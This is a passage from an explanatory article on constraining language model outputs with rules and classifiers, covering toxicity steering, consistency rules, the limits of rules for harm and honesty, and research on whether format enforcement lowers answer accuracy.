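Here too, the same classifier steers the model and labels its output as toxic or not. Ahmed and colleagues argue that it can therefore serve as the ground truth. That is reasonable for testing how well the method maximises a score, but it doesn't show how many of the texts a person would find offensive. The method can also be used to increase toxicity. With that goal, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose to 93.75%.

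A learned score can cover attributes that nobody knows how to define in words, but it doesn't guarantee that a text has them. With a word list, anyone can check whether a text complies, and Ctrl-G can make every text comply. TRACE and SConE are soft constraints because they only make a high score more likely. The classifier's score can also be wrong, which lets some harmful texts through and makes some harmless ones less likely.

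### What can be written as a rule

Rules on format are the easiest case because a short program can check them from the text alone. Examples are "the reply is valid JSON", "the summary has at most 32 words" and "the leaflet mentions the maximum dose".

Rules can also connect several answers. The formula "bird implies animal" forbids a model from answering yes to whether an albatross is a bird but no to whether it is an animal. Semantic loss can penalise such contradictions in the same way as violations of the driving rule. This avoids the difficulty of long texts, because each answer is a single token whose probability the model provides directly. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) takes this approach to consistency and draws on semantic loss. Consistent answers can still be false, since answering no to both questions also satisfies the formula.

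Whether a text is harmful usually depends on its context as well as its words. A list that bans slurs lets a polite threat pass, and it stops a historian from quoting a racist law. Telling a nurse what dose of a medicine is dangerous is useful, but the same answer could help someone in crisis harm themselves. A rule that checks only the reply cannot separate these two cases, and a rule that also checks the conversation would need a reliable way to tell who is asking and why.

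Honesty is even harder to capture in a rule, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. A rule against lying would have to refer to what the model represents as true, so its detector would have to read the model's internal states as well as its text.

### Do rules make the answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning but help with classification, where they limit the model to the possible answers. The harm may be greatest for small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following the format can take up a substantial part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. It warns that the result can be a wrong answer in a valid format, which software accepts without raising an error.

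Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) later examined whether blocking causes the drop in accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, they tested ten models on the same prompts with and without blocking. For six models with downloadable weights, just asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for blocking. Letting the model answer freely first and then convert its answer to the format recovered most of the loss.

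Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did very badly when the software enforced some formats. Enforcing XML lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 59 points. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking outputs that break a rule cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the right answer satisfies the rule. Blocking then removes only wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the right answer's probability cannot fall. In tests on open models under these conditions, blocking matched or improved accuracy. For example, one small model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% on a task that required joining the last letters of several names.

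This is compatible with the finding that blocking distorts the output, because the two results use different comparisons. Suppose that in the example with A and B, every valid text starting with B is correct and every text starting with A is wrong. Without any control, the model writes a correct text with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Blocking raises this to 0.1, while the exact calculation would raise it to 0.91, so blocking does no harm here but misses almost all of the possible gain. The binary strings are also consistent with this, since many of those that ended in 1 without the grammar did not have five digits.

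The condition that the right answer must satisfy the rule deserves the most attention in safety-critical uses. Nguyen and colleagues note that it usually holds when a rule fixes only the format. But suppose a medical assistant must fill in a "dose" field with a number. If the right answer is "do not take this, call a doctor", the format has no place for it, and blocking will make the model write a number.
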